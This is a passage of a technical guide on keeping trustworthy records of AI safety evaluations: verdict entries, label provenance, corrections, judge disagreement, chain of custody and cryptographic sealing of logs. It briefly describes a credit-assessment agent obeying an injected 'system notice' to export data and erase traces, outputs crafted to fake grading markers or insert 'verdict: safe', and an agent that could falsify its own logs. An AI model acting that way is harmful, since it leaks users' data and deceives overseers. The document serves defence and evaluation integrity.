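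PROV also doesn't protect against alteration. Somebody who changes "unsafe" to "safe" in line 9 leaves a valid history that satisfies the local profile, because neither digest covers the verdict. Adding a third digest to the same file would not help, since the same person could recompute it. Protection has to come from outside PROV, such as from signatures and hash chains. A developer who signs a PROV file should keep the exact file they signed. Reordering its statements produces an equivalent file under the Recommendation, but the digest changes and the signature no longer verifies.

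## Attaching labels, automated verdicts and human judgments

In the PROV statements for the drug question, judging is a separate activity. A developer should record it separately in any format, because one output can receive several judgments from different authors at different times. The fourth answer to the drug question might get an automated verdict on Monday, a human judgment on Thursday and another automated verdict in March, after the developer tightens its rubric. If the record has a single "verdict" field, each new judgment overwrites the previous one.

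Each judgment must point to exactly one attempt, and tools for importing human reviews make this easy to get wrong. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* describes a function, `precomputed_scores`, that reads ratings from a file and attaches them to a log by prompt identifier. The attempt number is optional, and a rating without one applies to every attempt at that prompt. If the 200 reviewed outputs in the example are a random sample, they come from about 164 different prompts. Without attempt numbers, the import would attach human judgments to every attempt at those prompts, about 820 in total, although people read only 200 outputs.

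### The contents of a verdict entry

This is a full entry for the automated verdict on the fourth answer to the drug question, with shortened digests and an invented judge:

```json
{
  "verdict_id": "urn:uuid:e05d7a34-91c2-4b7f-8d16-2f6ac9307b5e",
  "attempt": "urn:uuid:7c1e9b52-3f0a-4d68-9a27-b4e5d1c60f83",
  "text_read": {
    "answer_sha256": "9f2c",
    "grading_prompt_sha256": "41be",
    "scope": "question and final answer"
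  },
  "judge": {
    "type": "model",
    "model_requested": "judge-model-2026-09-01",
    "model_answered": "judge-model-2026-09-01",
    "settings_sent": {"temperature": 0},
    "scorer": "harm-scorer 2.3.0"
  },
  "rubric": {"version": 4, "sha256": "c07d"},
  "reference_label": {"id": "drug-dose", "version": 2, "sha256": "8a15"},
  "started": "2026-11-16T11:05:10Z",
  "ended": "2026-11-16T11:05:14Z",
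  "author": "evaluation team",
  "value": "safe",
  "reason": "States the licensed maximum and warns against exceeding it.",
  "quote": "Do not take more than this in 24 hours.",
  "replaces": null
}
```

The verdict has its own identifier because the attempt may receive other verdicts. The `author` is whoever is responsible for the judgment, and `replaces` would hold the identifier of an earlier verdict that this one corrects.

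The entry has two digests of the text because the judge rarely receives the output alone. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, Inspect inserts the answer into a template and rewrites any text in it that imitates the template's older start and end markers, so that a model can't fake the end of its answer. A digest of the rewritten answer wouldn't match the output's digest, and the mismatch would occur on outputs that may be attempts to manipulate the judge. The scorer should therefore compute `answer_sha256` from the answer as received, before any rewriting, and a second digest from the complete grading prompt.

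Inspect's default templates also put a new random code on the markers in every grading request. As a result, nobody can rebuild the prompt from the template and the output, so the developer has to store the prompt's text as well as its digest. Rescoring a log may also not reproduce the original grades exactly, because the code changes with each request.

The `scope` field shows how much of the attempt the judge could assess. By default, Inspect's model judges see the original question and the final answer but not the steps in between. If an agent deletes a folder it was told to protect and then writes a refusal, the judge would see the refusal but not the deletion. The `include_history` option adds the conversation to what the judge sees.

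The entry should record the judge settings that the software actually sent, because the requested ones may not take effect. For example, a developer who asks for a temperature (the setting for randomness) of 0 may not get it, since Inspect drops the setting, with a warning, when an OpenAI model is reasoning. If nobody chooses the settings, the judge runs with its provider's defaults, often a temperature of 1.0 and no fixed seed, so borderline verdicts can change from run to run.

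Rubrics and judge prompts change with software updates too. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined the judge prompts that eight evaluation frameworks ship. Three prompts in the DeepEval package changed between versions 4.1.5 and 4.2.0. One change corrected the scoring direction described in a prompt, and the other two removed the phrase "otherwise I WILL DIE". Gozel identified each prompt by package version, file path and SHA-256 digest. The digest is the most useful of the three for a developer who edits a shipped prompt locally, because the package version stays the same.

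A verdict needs a reason that people can check, and preferably a code that software can count. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* lists standard codes, including `refusal`, `no_response` and `grader_failed`. With these codes, readers can tell whether the evaluated model gave no answer or the judge gave no usable verdict. Scoring may still have failed if no code was recorded.

Human judgments need the same fields, with the reviewer's name or pseudonym in place of the model's name. The start and end times help expose the invented verdicts described earlier, since nobody can read 200 long answers in ten minutes. The entry should also record whether the reviewer saw the automated verdict first. If they did, their agreement with it is weaker evidence that the automated judge was right.

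### Where the reference label came from

A reference label applies to many attempts, so it needs its own entry with an author, a date, a version and the method used to obtain it. The method matters most when the developer uses labels to test the judge.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) calls a label *provenance-inherited* if it comes from how the item was produced and not from reading the item without knowing its origin. The origin might be the model that wrote an answer, the instruction that model received, or which side of a pair the answer is on.

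Suppose the developer tests its judge before the run. It has a model with reckless instructions answer 100 prompts and a model with careful instructions answer the same 100. It labels the reckless answers "unsafe" and the careful ones "safe" without reading them. People later read all 200 and find every label correct. But the careful answers are all one-sentence refusals and the reckless ones run to several paragraphs, so a judge that labels every answer over 50 words unsafe would match all 200 labels. In the real run, that judge would fail a long, accurate answer to the drug question and pass a single sentence recommending three times the maximum dose.

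To measure this weakness, Chen and colleagues define the *validation power* of a set of labels:

$$VP = a_{\text{hum}} - a_{\text{imp}}$$

Here $a_{\text{hum}}$ is human readers' agreement with the labels, and $a_{\text{imp}}$ is the highest agreement reached by simple programs that use features such as length and punctuation and can't assess the quality in question. Both values are corrected for chance. If the difference between them is near zero, even high agreement between a judge and the labels shows almost nothing.

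In a set of 5,078 pairs with inherited labels, a program that used only surface features picked the preferred side 99.6% of the time. On the four public label sets that Chen and colleagues could test in pairs, such programs were right 55% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The highest public figure, 67.4%, doesn't fit the theory well because it came from MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes and should have been harder to predict. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether their definition is incomplete or people's preferences depend substantially on length.

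The paper's other experiment suggests that a leaky label set could hide a judge's failure to notice overstated claims. Three people decided which small edits to scientific claims took a claim further beyond its evidence. Each of seven judges had a cut-off that kept most harmless edits from changing its verdict, and on average they held their verdicts on 94.5% of those edits. But they changed their verdicts on only 31.9% of the edits that took a claim further beyond its evidence, and on 21% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". The experiment used scientific claims, not safety tests, and the paper doesn't measure how much inherited labels inflate a judge's apparent accuracy. Still, the developer can easily check for this risk by testing a rule that uses only length against its labels, and can publish the result beside the judge's.

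If a script assigns the label "refuse" to every prompt in a file called `harmful-requests`, those labels are inherited, and some of the prompts may deserve an answer. The label "state the licensed maximum and warn against exceeding it" isn't inherited if its author looked up the dose. Chen and colleagues ask anyone who releases labels to state how they obtained each one and to release the field that holds the production condition, so that others can test for leaks.

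Some safety tests have no label for each prompt. For tests of refusal or toxicity, UK AISI suggests writing the criterion into the judge's template. The rubric then also serves as the label, so its version matters for tracing both the judge's instructions and the label.

### Correcting a verdict

If a reviewer disagrees with the judge, the developer should add the reviewer's verdict as a second entry. Overwriting the judge's verdict would make it look as if the judge had agreed with the reviewer, and nobody could measure the judge's error rate. The developer should edit a verdict only if it was recorded wrongly or came from a faulty scorer.

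Each score edit in Inspect records the earlier value, the author, the reason and a timestamp. UK AISI explains that an edit also adds an event to the attempt's transcript and, by default, recomputes the run's metrics. If the editor supplies new metadata, it replaces everything the scorer stored there, which can include the judge's grading conversation. The old metadata remains in the score's history, but readers have to know to look there. The author field is free text, so the name in it is an unverified claim about who made the change.

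A developer can also rescore a whole log with a new judge. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, Inspect adds the new scores beside the old ones by default, while its overwrite mode removes the old ones. A safety evaluator should keep the default.

Sometimes an attempt shouldn't count, for instance because the sandbox was broken. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes two commands for this. `exclude` changes the attempt's scores to NaN, Inspect's mark for a missing score, so the metrics leave them out. `zero` gives the attempt the score an empty attempt would get, which the developer obtains by running the same task with a program that does nothing. Both commands record an author and a reason, keep the earlier score in the history, recompute the metrics and rewrite the log in place.

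`zero` suits capability tests, where a model that cheated should get no credit. In a safety test, an empty answer usually counts as safe, so zeroing an unsafe attempt would record it as safe.

Both commands also apply to every attempt at a prompt unless the user adds `--epoch`, so someone who means to exclude ten answers could remove 50. Inspect's `invalidate_samples` function avoids this by taking the UUIDs of the attempts. UK AISI notes that an eval set automatically retries a log with invalidated samples, so the developer should use this function only if it wants replacement answers.

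### What ten exclusions do to the rate

Excluding ten verdicts from the example changes the 10% rate by a small amount that depends on which ten they are and how the software averages. One method divides the unsafe verdicts by all the verdicts that remain. Inspect by default averages the attempts at each prompt first and then averages the prompts. The two methods agree while every prompt has five verdicts, but exclusions can separate them:

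| Ten excluded verdicts | Rate over attempts | Rate over prompts | Prompts counted as unscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, all from two prompts that failed five times | 9.55% | 9.55% | 2 |
| Unsafe, one from each of ten prompts that failed five times | 9.55% | 10.00% | 0 |
| Unsafe, one from each of ten prompts that failed once | 9.55% | 9.50% | 0 |
| Safe, one from each of ten prompts that failed once | 10.05% | 10.13% | 0 |

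In the second row, a reader who checks only the published rate and the count of unscored samples wouldn't notice the exclusions. Each of the ten prompts still has four unsafe verdicts, so its average stays at 100% and the rate doesn't change. The count doesn't change either, because UK AISI calculates it after averaging the attempts, and a prompt with four remaining verdicts counts as scored.

The changes in the table are small because ten attempts are only 0.5% of the total. If someone forgets `--epoch` and excludes all 50 attempts at ten prompts that always failed, the rate falls to 7.7% (150 of 1,950).

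A reader needs the UUIDs of the excluded attempts, their earlier verdicts, the author, date and reason for each exclusion, and the rate of unsafe attempts with and without the exclusions. The reader also needs to know whether the developer wrote the exclusion rule before seeing the verdicts. Excluding attempts in which the sandbox failed is reasonable, but if somebody checked the sandbox only for unsafe attempts, every exclusion would lower the rate.

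If the earlier verdicts are unavailable, the reader can still calculate limits on the unsafe rate. With 190 unsafe verdicts among the remaining 1,990, the rate for all 2,000 attempts must be between 9.5% and 10%.

An exclusion may also be temporary. If the excluded attempt ended in an error, the command leaves that error in place, so a later retry of the log runs the attempt again and replaces the exclusion.

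### When a verdict counts as proof

A verdict can have a complete entry even if it isn't based on anything the agent did. EIO-Agents, a specification proposed by Bousetouane, sets rules for what a verdict may be based on. It breaks an evaluation into *claims*, such as "at turn 5, the agent carried out an instruction it should not have trusted", and requires each claim to cite evidence.

Each piece of evidence has a type (such as a passage from the agent's answer, a tool call or a user's message), a source, and an anchor, which is how precisely the citation locates the evidence. Evidence can *witness* the agent's behaviour only if its type and source both qualify and fit each other. Of the 110 combinations of type and source, 11 qualify outright, and another three qualify if the claim also cites the tool call that produced the result. User messages, retrieved documents and policy texts never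 qualify, though a claim can cite them as context. A judge's quotation that appears in no source never qualifies either.

A claim $c$ is proven under this rule:

$$\text{proven}(c) \iff d \in \{\text{code}, \text{human}\} \;\land\; w \;\land\; (\text{exact} \lor \text{confirmed})$$

Here $d$ is who or what decided the claim, and $w$ means that at least one cited item witnesses the behaviour and has a precise enough anchor. "Exact" means that the check detected the behaviour itself. If the check detected only a narrower sign of the behaviour, that sign must be "confirmed", meaning that it appeared again in every re-run.

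A model's verdict always fails the first condition, however many models agree. Bousetouane argues that agreement raises confidence in an interpretation without changing the evidence. The specification then recommends PASS, REVIEW or BLOCK for the agent's release. Only a proven failure or a use that the deployer has prohibited leads to BLOCK, so a model's verdict alone can lead at most to REVIEW, where a person decides.

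Bousetouane applies the rules to three evaluations. In one, an agent that assessed credit applications received a message with a forwarded "system notice" containing instructions for the agent to export data to an outside email address and then delete the address from its notes. The agent made the tool call, code detected it, and the behaviour recurred in all five re-runs, so the claim was proven and the recommendation was BLOCK. In an evaluation of a healthcare agent, a panel of models produced 30 of the 34 findings. None was proven, and the recommendation was REVIEW. Across all three evaluations, the panels produced 47 findings, and none counted as proof.

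One objection is that some harms can only be detected by judgment. No program can reliably tell whether an answer about drug doses is dangerously misleading, and most of the 200 unsafe verdicts in the running example would probably be of this kind. Bousetouane concedes this, giving a fabricated clinical fact as an example. He answers that such findings keep their severity and evidence, that REVIEW still stops an automatic release, and that a human decision can turn them into proven findings.

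This is a sensible rule for deciding what may block a release without a person, but the word "proven" is misleading. Code can be wrong, as the many scorer bugs in Inspect's history show, and a tired reviewer can misread a real passage they cite. The specification states that a proven claim may be false. An unproven failure may also still be likely. A developer that published only its proven failures could report almost none in a test of medical advice, so it should publish both counts and have people read the unproven failures.

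The rules for evidence are more useful than the label. In the credit evaluation, 43 of the panel's 184 decisions rested only on a quotation that software couldn't find in the turn being assessed. Any evaluator can run this check by requiring each verdict to quote the output, as in the `quote` field above, and searching the output for the quotation.

EIO-Agents stores its results in a *portable evaluation record*, a file with the evidence, the claims and everything computed from them, including the recommendation. Software can recompute the recommendation from the claims. When Bousetouane changed a BLOCK to PASS by hand, three separate checks failed. The record must also list any planned checks that produced no claim and explain why, so readers don't mistake a missing result for a clean one. Recomputing doesn't show that the evaluation took place or that the original evidence is genuine.

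Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which maintains the specification and built the software used for all three evaluations. The only example from another evaluator is fictional. Use of the specification by independent evaluators would be better evidence that its rules suit other people's tests.

### Keeping disagreement in the record

Judges disagree with each other and with themselves, and a total can hide these disagreements. Epstein (2026) tested this in *Thumb on the scale* with 378 actions from a scripted crisis exercise. A judge set the number each action needed on a 20-sided die. The rolls stayed fixed, so only a different ruling could change an outcome. When the same judge ruled again, 3% to 6% of outcomes changed if it could only adjust a number from a rulebook, and 14% to 16% changed if it chose the number on its own.

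A panel of four judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes moved by only 8, so 24 changes must have gone in one direction and 16 in the other. In the same way, an unsafe rate can stay steady while the judge's verdicts on individual outputs change.

If the developer's judge behaved like Epstein's, judging all 2,000 outputs again would change 60 to 120 verdicts under the stricter procedure and 280 to 320 under the looser one. Epstein hasn't yet tested the grading of AI outputs against a rubric, so these numbers are only a guide. The developer can get its own figures by judging a few hundred outputs twice and keeping both sets of verdicts. Epstein also proposes that evaluators publish a short statement of how they judged, how often repeat verdicts differed and how many verdicts each conclusion rests on (15, for one published finding from the exercise).

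When several judges assess each output, the rule for combining them can matter more than any single verdict. Suppose three judges assess the 2,000 outputs. All three call 150 outputs unsafe, exactly two call another 50 unsafe, and one alone calls another 60 unsafe:

| Rule for "unsafe" | Outputs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges agree | 150 | 7.5% |
| At least two agree | 200 | 10% |
| Any one judge is enough | 260 | 13% |

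All three rates correctly describe the same 6,000 verdicts. If a developer keeps only the combined result, it can't calculate the other two rates, and a reader who prefers the cautious rule can't apply it.

Inspect stores each panel judge's vote in the score's metadata, under `panel`. UK AISI changed the default rule so that a verdict wins only if more than half of the panel returns it. If one of three judges answers "safe", one answers "unsafe" and the third gives no readable verdict, the attempt has no score. Under the older rule, which is still available, the most common verdict wins and the order of the judges in the configuration breaks ties. The record therefore needs to include which rule was used and, for the older rule, the order of the judges. An edit that replaces the metadata also removes the votes from the current score.

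Some evaluators save money by running a cheap judge first and an expensive one only if needed. Inspect's `cascade` does this, stopping at the first judge that marks the answer correct, and stores the deciding judge's name in the `decided_by` field. If "correct" means safe and the first judge is a program that looks for "I can't help with that", an answer that opens with those words and then gives harmful instructions anyway will never reach the expensive judge. The `decided_by` field lets a reviewer find the attempts that only the program assessed and sample them.

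Disagreement among people can reveal a fault in the rubric. Chen and colleagues' three annotators usually agreed, but on one batch of 46 edits, one annotator marked 32 as changing the claim while the other two almost never did. From the separate labels, the researchers discovered that their instructions didn't say whether naming something more precisely changes what a sentence claims. A majority vote would have settled nearly every case and hidden the problem. In the example, two reviewers might disagree about whether an answer that gives the right dose but no warning is unsafe. The developer should keep both verdicts, add the decision of whoever resolves the dispute as a third entry, and clarify the rubric under a new version number.

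## Keeping custody of the records

A verdict entry can record the judge, the rubric and the exact text the judge read, but someone with write access to the log can still change any of these later. Neither lineage nor PROV is designed to detect such changes, so the developer also needs a chain of custody.

### The steps of forensic practice

NIST's main guidance on digital evidence, *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006) by Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, advises investigators to log everyone who had custody of the evidence, what they did to it and when. It also advises them to lock the evidence away between uses, examine only a copy, and verify that the original and the copy are intact. ISO/IEC 27037, an international guideline from 2012, covers how to identify, collect, copy and preserve digital evidence. Its custody record includes a unique identifier for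 the evidence, who accessed it, when and where, why it was taken out of storage, and any unavoidable changes, with the name of the person responsible.

The same steps work for the run of 2,000 attempts:

| Step | Forensic examiner | Evaluation developer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Lists and numbers the items that may hold evidence | Lists the log, raw requests, labels, rubric and review files before the run |
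| Collect | Takes the device or copies its data | Has the harness store each attempt while it happens |
| Seal | Closes the item in tamper-evident packaging | Computes a digest when each attempt ends |
| Log transfers | Notes who handed what to whom, when and why | Does the same for every export and import, with the file's digest |
| Preserve the original | Locks it away | Puts the first version in write-once storage |
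| Work on a copy | Examines a verified duplicate | Rescores, edits and converts only copies |
| Account for gaps | Explains any period nobody can vouch for | Explains missing attempts and unprotected periods |

The spreadsheet error described earlier happened during a transfer, when an analyst sorted the reviewers' verdicts. Under custody rules, the review tool would have sealed its file of verdicts before the analyst received it. Anyone could then have compared that file with the imported one and found about 36 changed verdicts.

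Some gaps in custody are easier to close for digital evidence than for physical evidence such as a bag of powder, which has no digest to check. Suppose the log spends a weekend on a shared drive where twelve people can edit it. If Monday's digest matches the one the developer published on Friday, the log's contents are the same as they were on Friday, though someone could have changed them and then restored them exactly.

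### What courts and laboratories ask for

US courts set a fairly low bar for admitting a record. Rule 901(a) in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011) requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims. A gap in custody often reduces the weight of the evidence without keeping it out of court.

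Two rules from December 2017 let a party authenticate electronic records by submitting a qualified person's written certification instead of calling a witness in court. According to *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money*, Rule 902(13) covers records from an electronic process or system "that produces an accurate result". Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which the certifier usually authenticates by showing that the digests of the original and the copy match. The party must notify the opposing party of the certification so that the opposing party can challenge it.

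An evaluation log could need both certifications, one for the harness that generated it and one for the copy in court. Matching digests make the second easy. The first is harder, because the certifier would have to say that a particular version of the harness produced accurate results, and Inspect's list of fixes shows how often that needs checking. The certificate only establishes that the log is authentic, so the other side can still argue that the judge that scored the outputs misread them.

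Courts have no settled rule yet for verdicts that a model produces. The proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. Furman (2026) wrote in May, in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, that the committee had revised the proposal and did not recommend acting on it then. The U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) also describes a possible Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which the committee had prepared but not approved. Under that rule, the challenger would first have to produce evidence that an item is fake, and only then would the other side have to show that it is more likely than not authentic.

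ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, is more useful as a daily guide. Clause 7.5 of the 2017 edition requires laboratories to record original observations when they make them and to link each one to a specific task. The record must identify who did the work and who checked it. If someone amends the record, the laboratory must keep both versions and note the date, what changed and who was responsible. A harness that overwrites old scores or a script that reconstructs attempts from a folder of outputs would break this clause. The standard binds a laboratory only if the laboratory seeks accreditation or a customer or regulator requires compliance.

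### A strict example: workplace drug tests

Truck drivers, pilots and other US transport workers take drug tests under 49 CFR Part 40, a US Department of Transportation (DOT) regulation. They can lose their jobs over a positive result, so the regulation has strict rules for linking each result to the right bottle and person. In eCFR's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2026), chain of custody runs from when the employee hands over the specimen until it is destroyed.

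The collector pours at least 30 millilitres of urine into one bottle and at least 15 into another, then closes, seals and dates both in front of the employee. The instructions for these steps use the phrase "You, not the employee" five times. The employee only initials the seals, to certify that the bottles contain their specimen. The second bottle is the *split specimen*, which a second laboratory can test if the employee disputes a positive result. The employee has 72 hours to request this test, according to Med-Stop's *How does an employee request a test of a split specimen?* (2023).

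The laboratory receives only one copy of the drug-testing custody form, and DOT treats an employee's signature on that copy as an error because it would identify the employee to the laboratory. An evaluator can similarly hide the tested model's name from judges, who might otherwise score their own company's model more leniently.

When a specimen arrives, the laboratory looks for "fatal flaws". If it finds one, it documents the flaw and stops, and the physician who reviews the results must cancel the test. DOT lists nine such flaws, and each suggests a reason to cancel an attempt in an evaluation:

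| Fatal flaw in a drug test | Equivalent in an evaluation |
|---|---|
| No custody form | An output with no attempt entry |
| A form but no specimen | A completed attempt with no output |
| No printed collector's name and no collector's signature | No harness version and no responsible person |
| Two collections on one form | Two attempts under one UUID |
| Different specimen numbers on bottle and form | A verdict whose UUID or digest doesn't match the output |
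| Broken seal or signs of tampering, with no usable split | A digest mismatch, with no intact second copy |
| Too little specimen, with no usable split | An output cut short, with no complete copy |
| Expired oral-fluid device | A harness, label or rubric version that the developer had withdrawn |
| Missing expiry date for an oral-fluid device that proves to have expired | A missing version number for something that proves to be a withdrawn version |

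Two sections of the regulation differ on the last flaw. The list above requires the laboratory to confirm that the device had expired, while DOT's instructions to laboratories treat the flaw as fatal if the laboratory can't determine the date. An evaluator should use the second version, because the first gives people a reason to leave out version numbers.

Less serious errors don't always cancel a test. DOT treats a missing signature from the scientist who certified a positive result as a correctable flaw, which cancels the test only if nobody corrects it. Two transposed digits in an employee's ID number must be documented but don't cancel the test. DOT is stricter about the specimen number because it links the bottle to the form. Likewise, a misspelt prompt title can stay in the evaluation log with a note, and a reviewer can supply a missing name in a dated statement, but a wrong UUID should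 cancel the verdict. If several records have the same fatal flaw, the developer should hold back the whole run, because a sorting error seldom affects only one record.

Corrections also stay visible. If a collector has swapped the labels on the two bottles, the laboratory strikes through each letter, writes the correct one beside it, and initials and dates the change.

### Where the analogy fails

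A cancelled drug test is "neither a positive nor a negative test", so it doesn't count against the employee. In a safety evaluation, cancelling an unsafe attempt would benefit the developer by lowering the unsafe rate. The developer should therefore apply the same automated checks to all 2,000 records, keep cancelled attempts in the log and publish how many there were.

Digital copies are exact, so twenty judges can assess the same output without using it up. But a copy of the log is a poor split specimen, because it repeats every error the harness made when it wrote the log. For a split specimen, the collector fills both bottles from the original container. The equivalent for an evaluation is a second recording of the original exchange. A separate program could record the raw requests and responses on their way to and from the provider and store them under someone else's control. Comparing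 the two records would then reveal a fault that changed the harness's copy.

Rerunning the model cannot replace a split specimen. Under DOT's rules, if the second laboratory confirms none of the first laboratory's findings, the physician cancels the test. Suppose the 200 unsafe outputs came from 200 prompts, each with a one-in-five chance of drawing an unsafe answer. If the developer reran each prompt once, only about 40 of the answers would be unsafe again. Applying DOT's rule would cancel the other 160 and cut the unsafe rate from 10% to 2.2% (40 of 1,840), even though the model did produce all 200 unsafe answers. A second run is a new measurement that should be reported alongside the first, and disputing the first requires examining its stored output.

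### Sealing records with digests

A digest of each record is the simplest digital seal, but anyone who can edit a record can also replace a digest stored beside it.

A *hash chain* makes this harder by including the previous digest in each new one:

$$h_i = H(i \,\|\, d_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $d_i$ is the digest of record $i$, $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, the bars mean the values are joined end to end, and $h_0$ is an agreed starting value. An edit to record 812 changes $d_{812}$ and every value from $h_{812}$ to $h_{2000}$. Anyone who kept the original $h_{2000}$ can detect the edit, even if the editor recomputed the whole chain.

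A *Merkle tree* combines digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single digest, the *root*, remains. The root depends on every record, as $h_{2000}$ does, but proving that one record belongs to the run takes much less data with a tree than with a chain. The chain's proof for record 1 needs the digests of the other 1,999 records, about 64 kilobytes, while the tree's proof needs only the neighbouring digest at each level. Eleven levels are enough for $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ records, so a proof in the example takes at most 11 digests, or 352 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a million records, a proof would need 20 digests.

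A tree can also grow as new records are added. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) distinguishes an *inclusion proof*, which shows that a record is in the tree, from a *consistency proof*, which shows that a later tree only adds to an earlier one. Suppose Monday's tree contains the 2,000 attempts and Thursday's also contains 200 human judgments. A consistency proof would show that nobody changed Monday's entries in between. This works only if each judgment is a separate entry. If the review tool writes the judgment into the attempt's record, that record's digest changes, and a legitimate addition looks the same as tampering.

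The developer then signs the root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature ties the root to the developer but doesn't stop the developer from altering the records and signing a new root. To address this, the developer gets an outside timestamp by sending the root to an independent service, which adds the time and signs both. The service receives only the 32-byte root, which reveals nothing about the prompts.

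The timestamp proves that the records existed by that time, but a developer could have changed them undetected before then. That window is an hour if the developer gets the timestamp an hour after the run, and may be weeks if the developer waits until publication. Kamimura suggests publishing roots to an outside system hourly or daily, depending on the risk.

### What a seal leaves open

A seal can't show that a record was true when the harness wrote it. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) explains that a valid signature shows who produced a record but doesn't guarantee that it's true, and that nobody can detect changes made before signing. If a fault shuffles the verdicts before the developer seals the log, every digest, proof and signature will still verify.

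A seal also cannot show that the log is complete. Kamimura rightly separates integrity from completeness but goes too far in presenting Merkle proofs and sequence numbers as proof that an auditor has received every record. They can show that nobody removed a record after it entered the log, but an attempt that was never logged has no sequence number and so leaves no gap.

For example, a developer could run the whole evaluation five times, seal only the run with the lowest unsafe rate and delete the others. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, the lowest rate among the five runs will average about 9.2%. The developer could lower the rate much further by leaving out individual unsafe attempts before numbering the rest.

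The developer can narrow this gap by registering a plan before the run. It lists the 2,000 attempts with their UUIDs and gets an outside timestamp for the list's digest. It then has to account for every identifier, including those of attempts that crashed. It could still register five plans and reveal only one, unless the timestamping service publishes a list of each developer's registered plans.

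### AuditWeave and the IETF drafts

Software for sealing records already exists. In July, *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presented a small Python library that stores the steps of a workflow as events in a hash chain. Each event links to the events it depended on, so a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to its sources. Human sign-off is one of the six event types, but personal signatures for reviewers are only planned.

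AuditWeave took 22.42 microseconds to record each event, compared with 0.24 microseconds to add an entry to an ordinary list. The example has about 26,200 events if the developer counts attempts, model calls, tool calls and judgments, so recording them would add roughly 0.6 seconds to the run.

Nakrani tested AuditWeave's chain with 2,000 random alterations, 500 each of edits, reorderings, deletions and insertions, and it detected all of them. Nakrani acknowledges that this result follows from the design, so the trials mainly confirm that the code works. None of them involved an attacker who recomputed the chain after changing the log, which AuditWeave can't detect without an outside reference. Nakrani leaves that reference to future work. The verification Nakrani describes also compares each event only with the one before it, so it would apparently accept a log missing its last 100 events.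 The developer should store the final digest and the expected number of events elsewhere.

Several proposals have also reached the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Birkholz and colleagues propose a common format for the messages, tool calls, results and reasoning in an agent's session, with a signature covering the whole record. A companion draft would carry these records inside vCon, a format for storing conversations. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes an archive containing a hash-chained log, a signature and a script for checking them.

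| | What it provides | How it seals | Protection if someone rebuilds the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakrani | Working library | Hash chain | None yet |
| Birkholz and colleagues | Record format | Signature on the whole record | Outside timestamp or public log, recommended where needed |
| Kamimura | Requirements for other formats | Hash chain, Merkle tree and signatures | Regular publication of the root |

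None of the drafts is a standard. In a presentation to the IETF, Birkholz and colleagues gave the lack of any IETF standard for such records as a reason for their proposal. An Internet-Draft expires after six months at most, and the IETF considers it inappropriate to cite one except as work in progress. The first version of the Birkholz draft expired on 29 August 2026, and the second is dated 31 August. A supplier that claims to follow one of these drafts should therefore name the version.

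The February version from Birkholz and colleagues would also need extra rules for evaluations. It has no dedicated field for a reference label or a verdict. Timestamps and identifiers for individual messages are optional, and a record with an empty list of entries is still valid. The session's identifier also appears in a header that the signature doesn't cover, so somebody could change the header without invalidating the signature. Software that files records by this header could then file a genuine conversation under the wrong attempt. It can catch this by comparing the header with the identifier inside the signed record.

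### Logs that tools rewrite

Evaluation tools often change logs for good reasons after a run. For example, Inspect's command for excluding attempts rewrites the file in place. This changes the file's digest, but the mismatch doesn't show whether someone corrected ten scores or replaced ten outputs. Inspect's edit history can document honest corrections, but anyone who can rewrite the file can also alter that history.

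The developer should copy each log to write-once storage as soon as it closes, before any clean-up or publishing command runs. People then edit a working copy. For each new version they keep, they add a custody entry with the old and new digests, the command, the reason and the person responsible. If the entry describes ten exclusions, comparing the two files should show ten changed scores, their edit entries and the recomputed metrics. A changed output would need a separate explanation.

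Harmless operations, such as compressing a file more strongly or converting it to a newer format, can also change its digest. The developer can avoid false alarms by also computing a digest of each record's content in a fixed form, with the fields always in the same order. If the file's digest changes but the record digests still match, the bytes have changed but the content of the records has not.

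Custody continues until disposal. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping records for at least 12 months, but some logs contain personal data or dangerous instructions that the developer may have to delete sooner. Kamimura suggests putting only digests in the permanent log and storing the content elsewhere. The developer can then delete an output, keep its digest, and log the date of the deletion, the reason and the person responsible. Readers can still see that the output existed, although nobody can judge it again.

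### Keeping the tested model away from its record

In a drug test, the collector fills and seals the bottles because the employee has an interest in the result. The records of a model's test likewise need to be kept by something other than the model. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries, and their format identifies the recording tool separately from the agent.

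The recorder has to run outside the sandbox. The sandbox should not contain any password for the log storage or any signing key, and the harness should capture tool results itself instead of relying on the agent's account of them. Before the run, the developer can try to edit and delete a test log from inside the sandbox. After the run, the developer can compare the number of model calls in the log with the provider's count. If the log has 12,000 calls and the provider counted 12,040, either 40 calls bypassed the recorder or retries are counted differently in the two totals, and the developer should find out which.

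The tested model can also indirectly influence what the harness records if the developer has it maintain the harness's code. Someone else should review its changes to the code before the run.

The record always includes the model's outputs, so the model supplies some of its content. In a plain-text log, an output that contains a line break followed by "verdict: safe" could be mistaken for a real verdict. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that malicious text in a stored record may affect AI systems that process it later, which includes a model that judges the log. The harness should therefore store outputs as data in their own field and never read verdicts or identifiers from them.

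### Good paperwork for tests that nobody did

Annie Dookhan worked as a chemist at a state drug laboratory in Boston from 2003 to 2012. She certified many samples as illegal drugs after only looking at them, and she sometimes added drugs to a sample so that a second test would match her result. She pleaded guilty in 2013. In April 2017, the highest court in Massachusetts dismissed 21,587 drug cases because of her misconduct.

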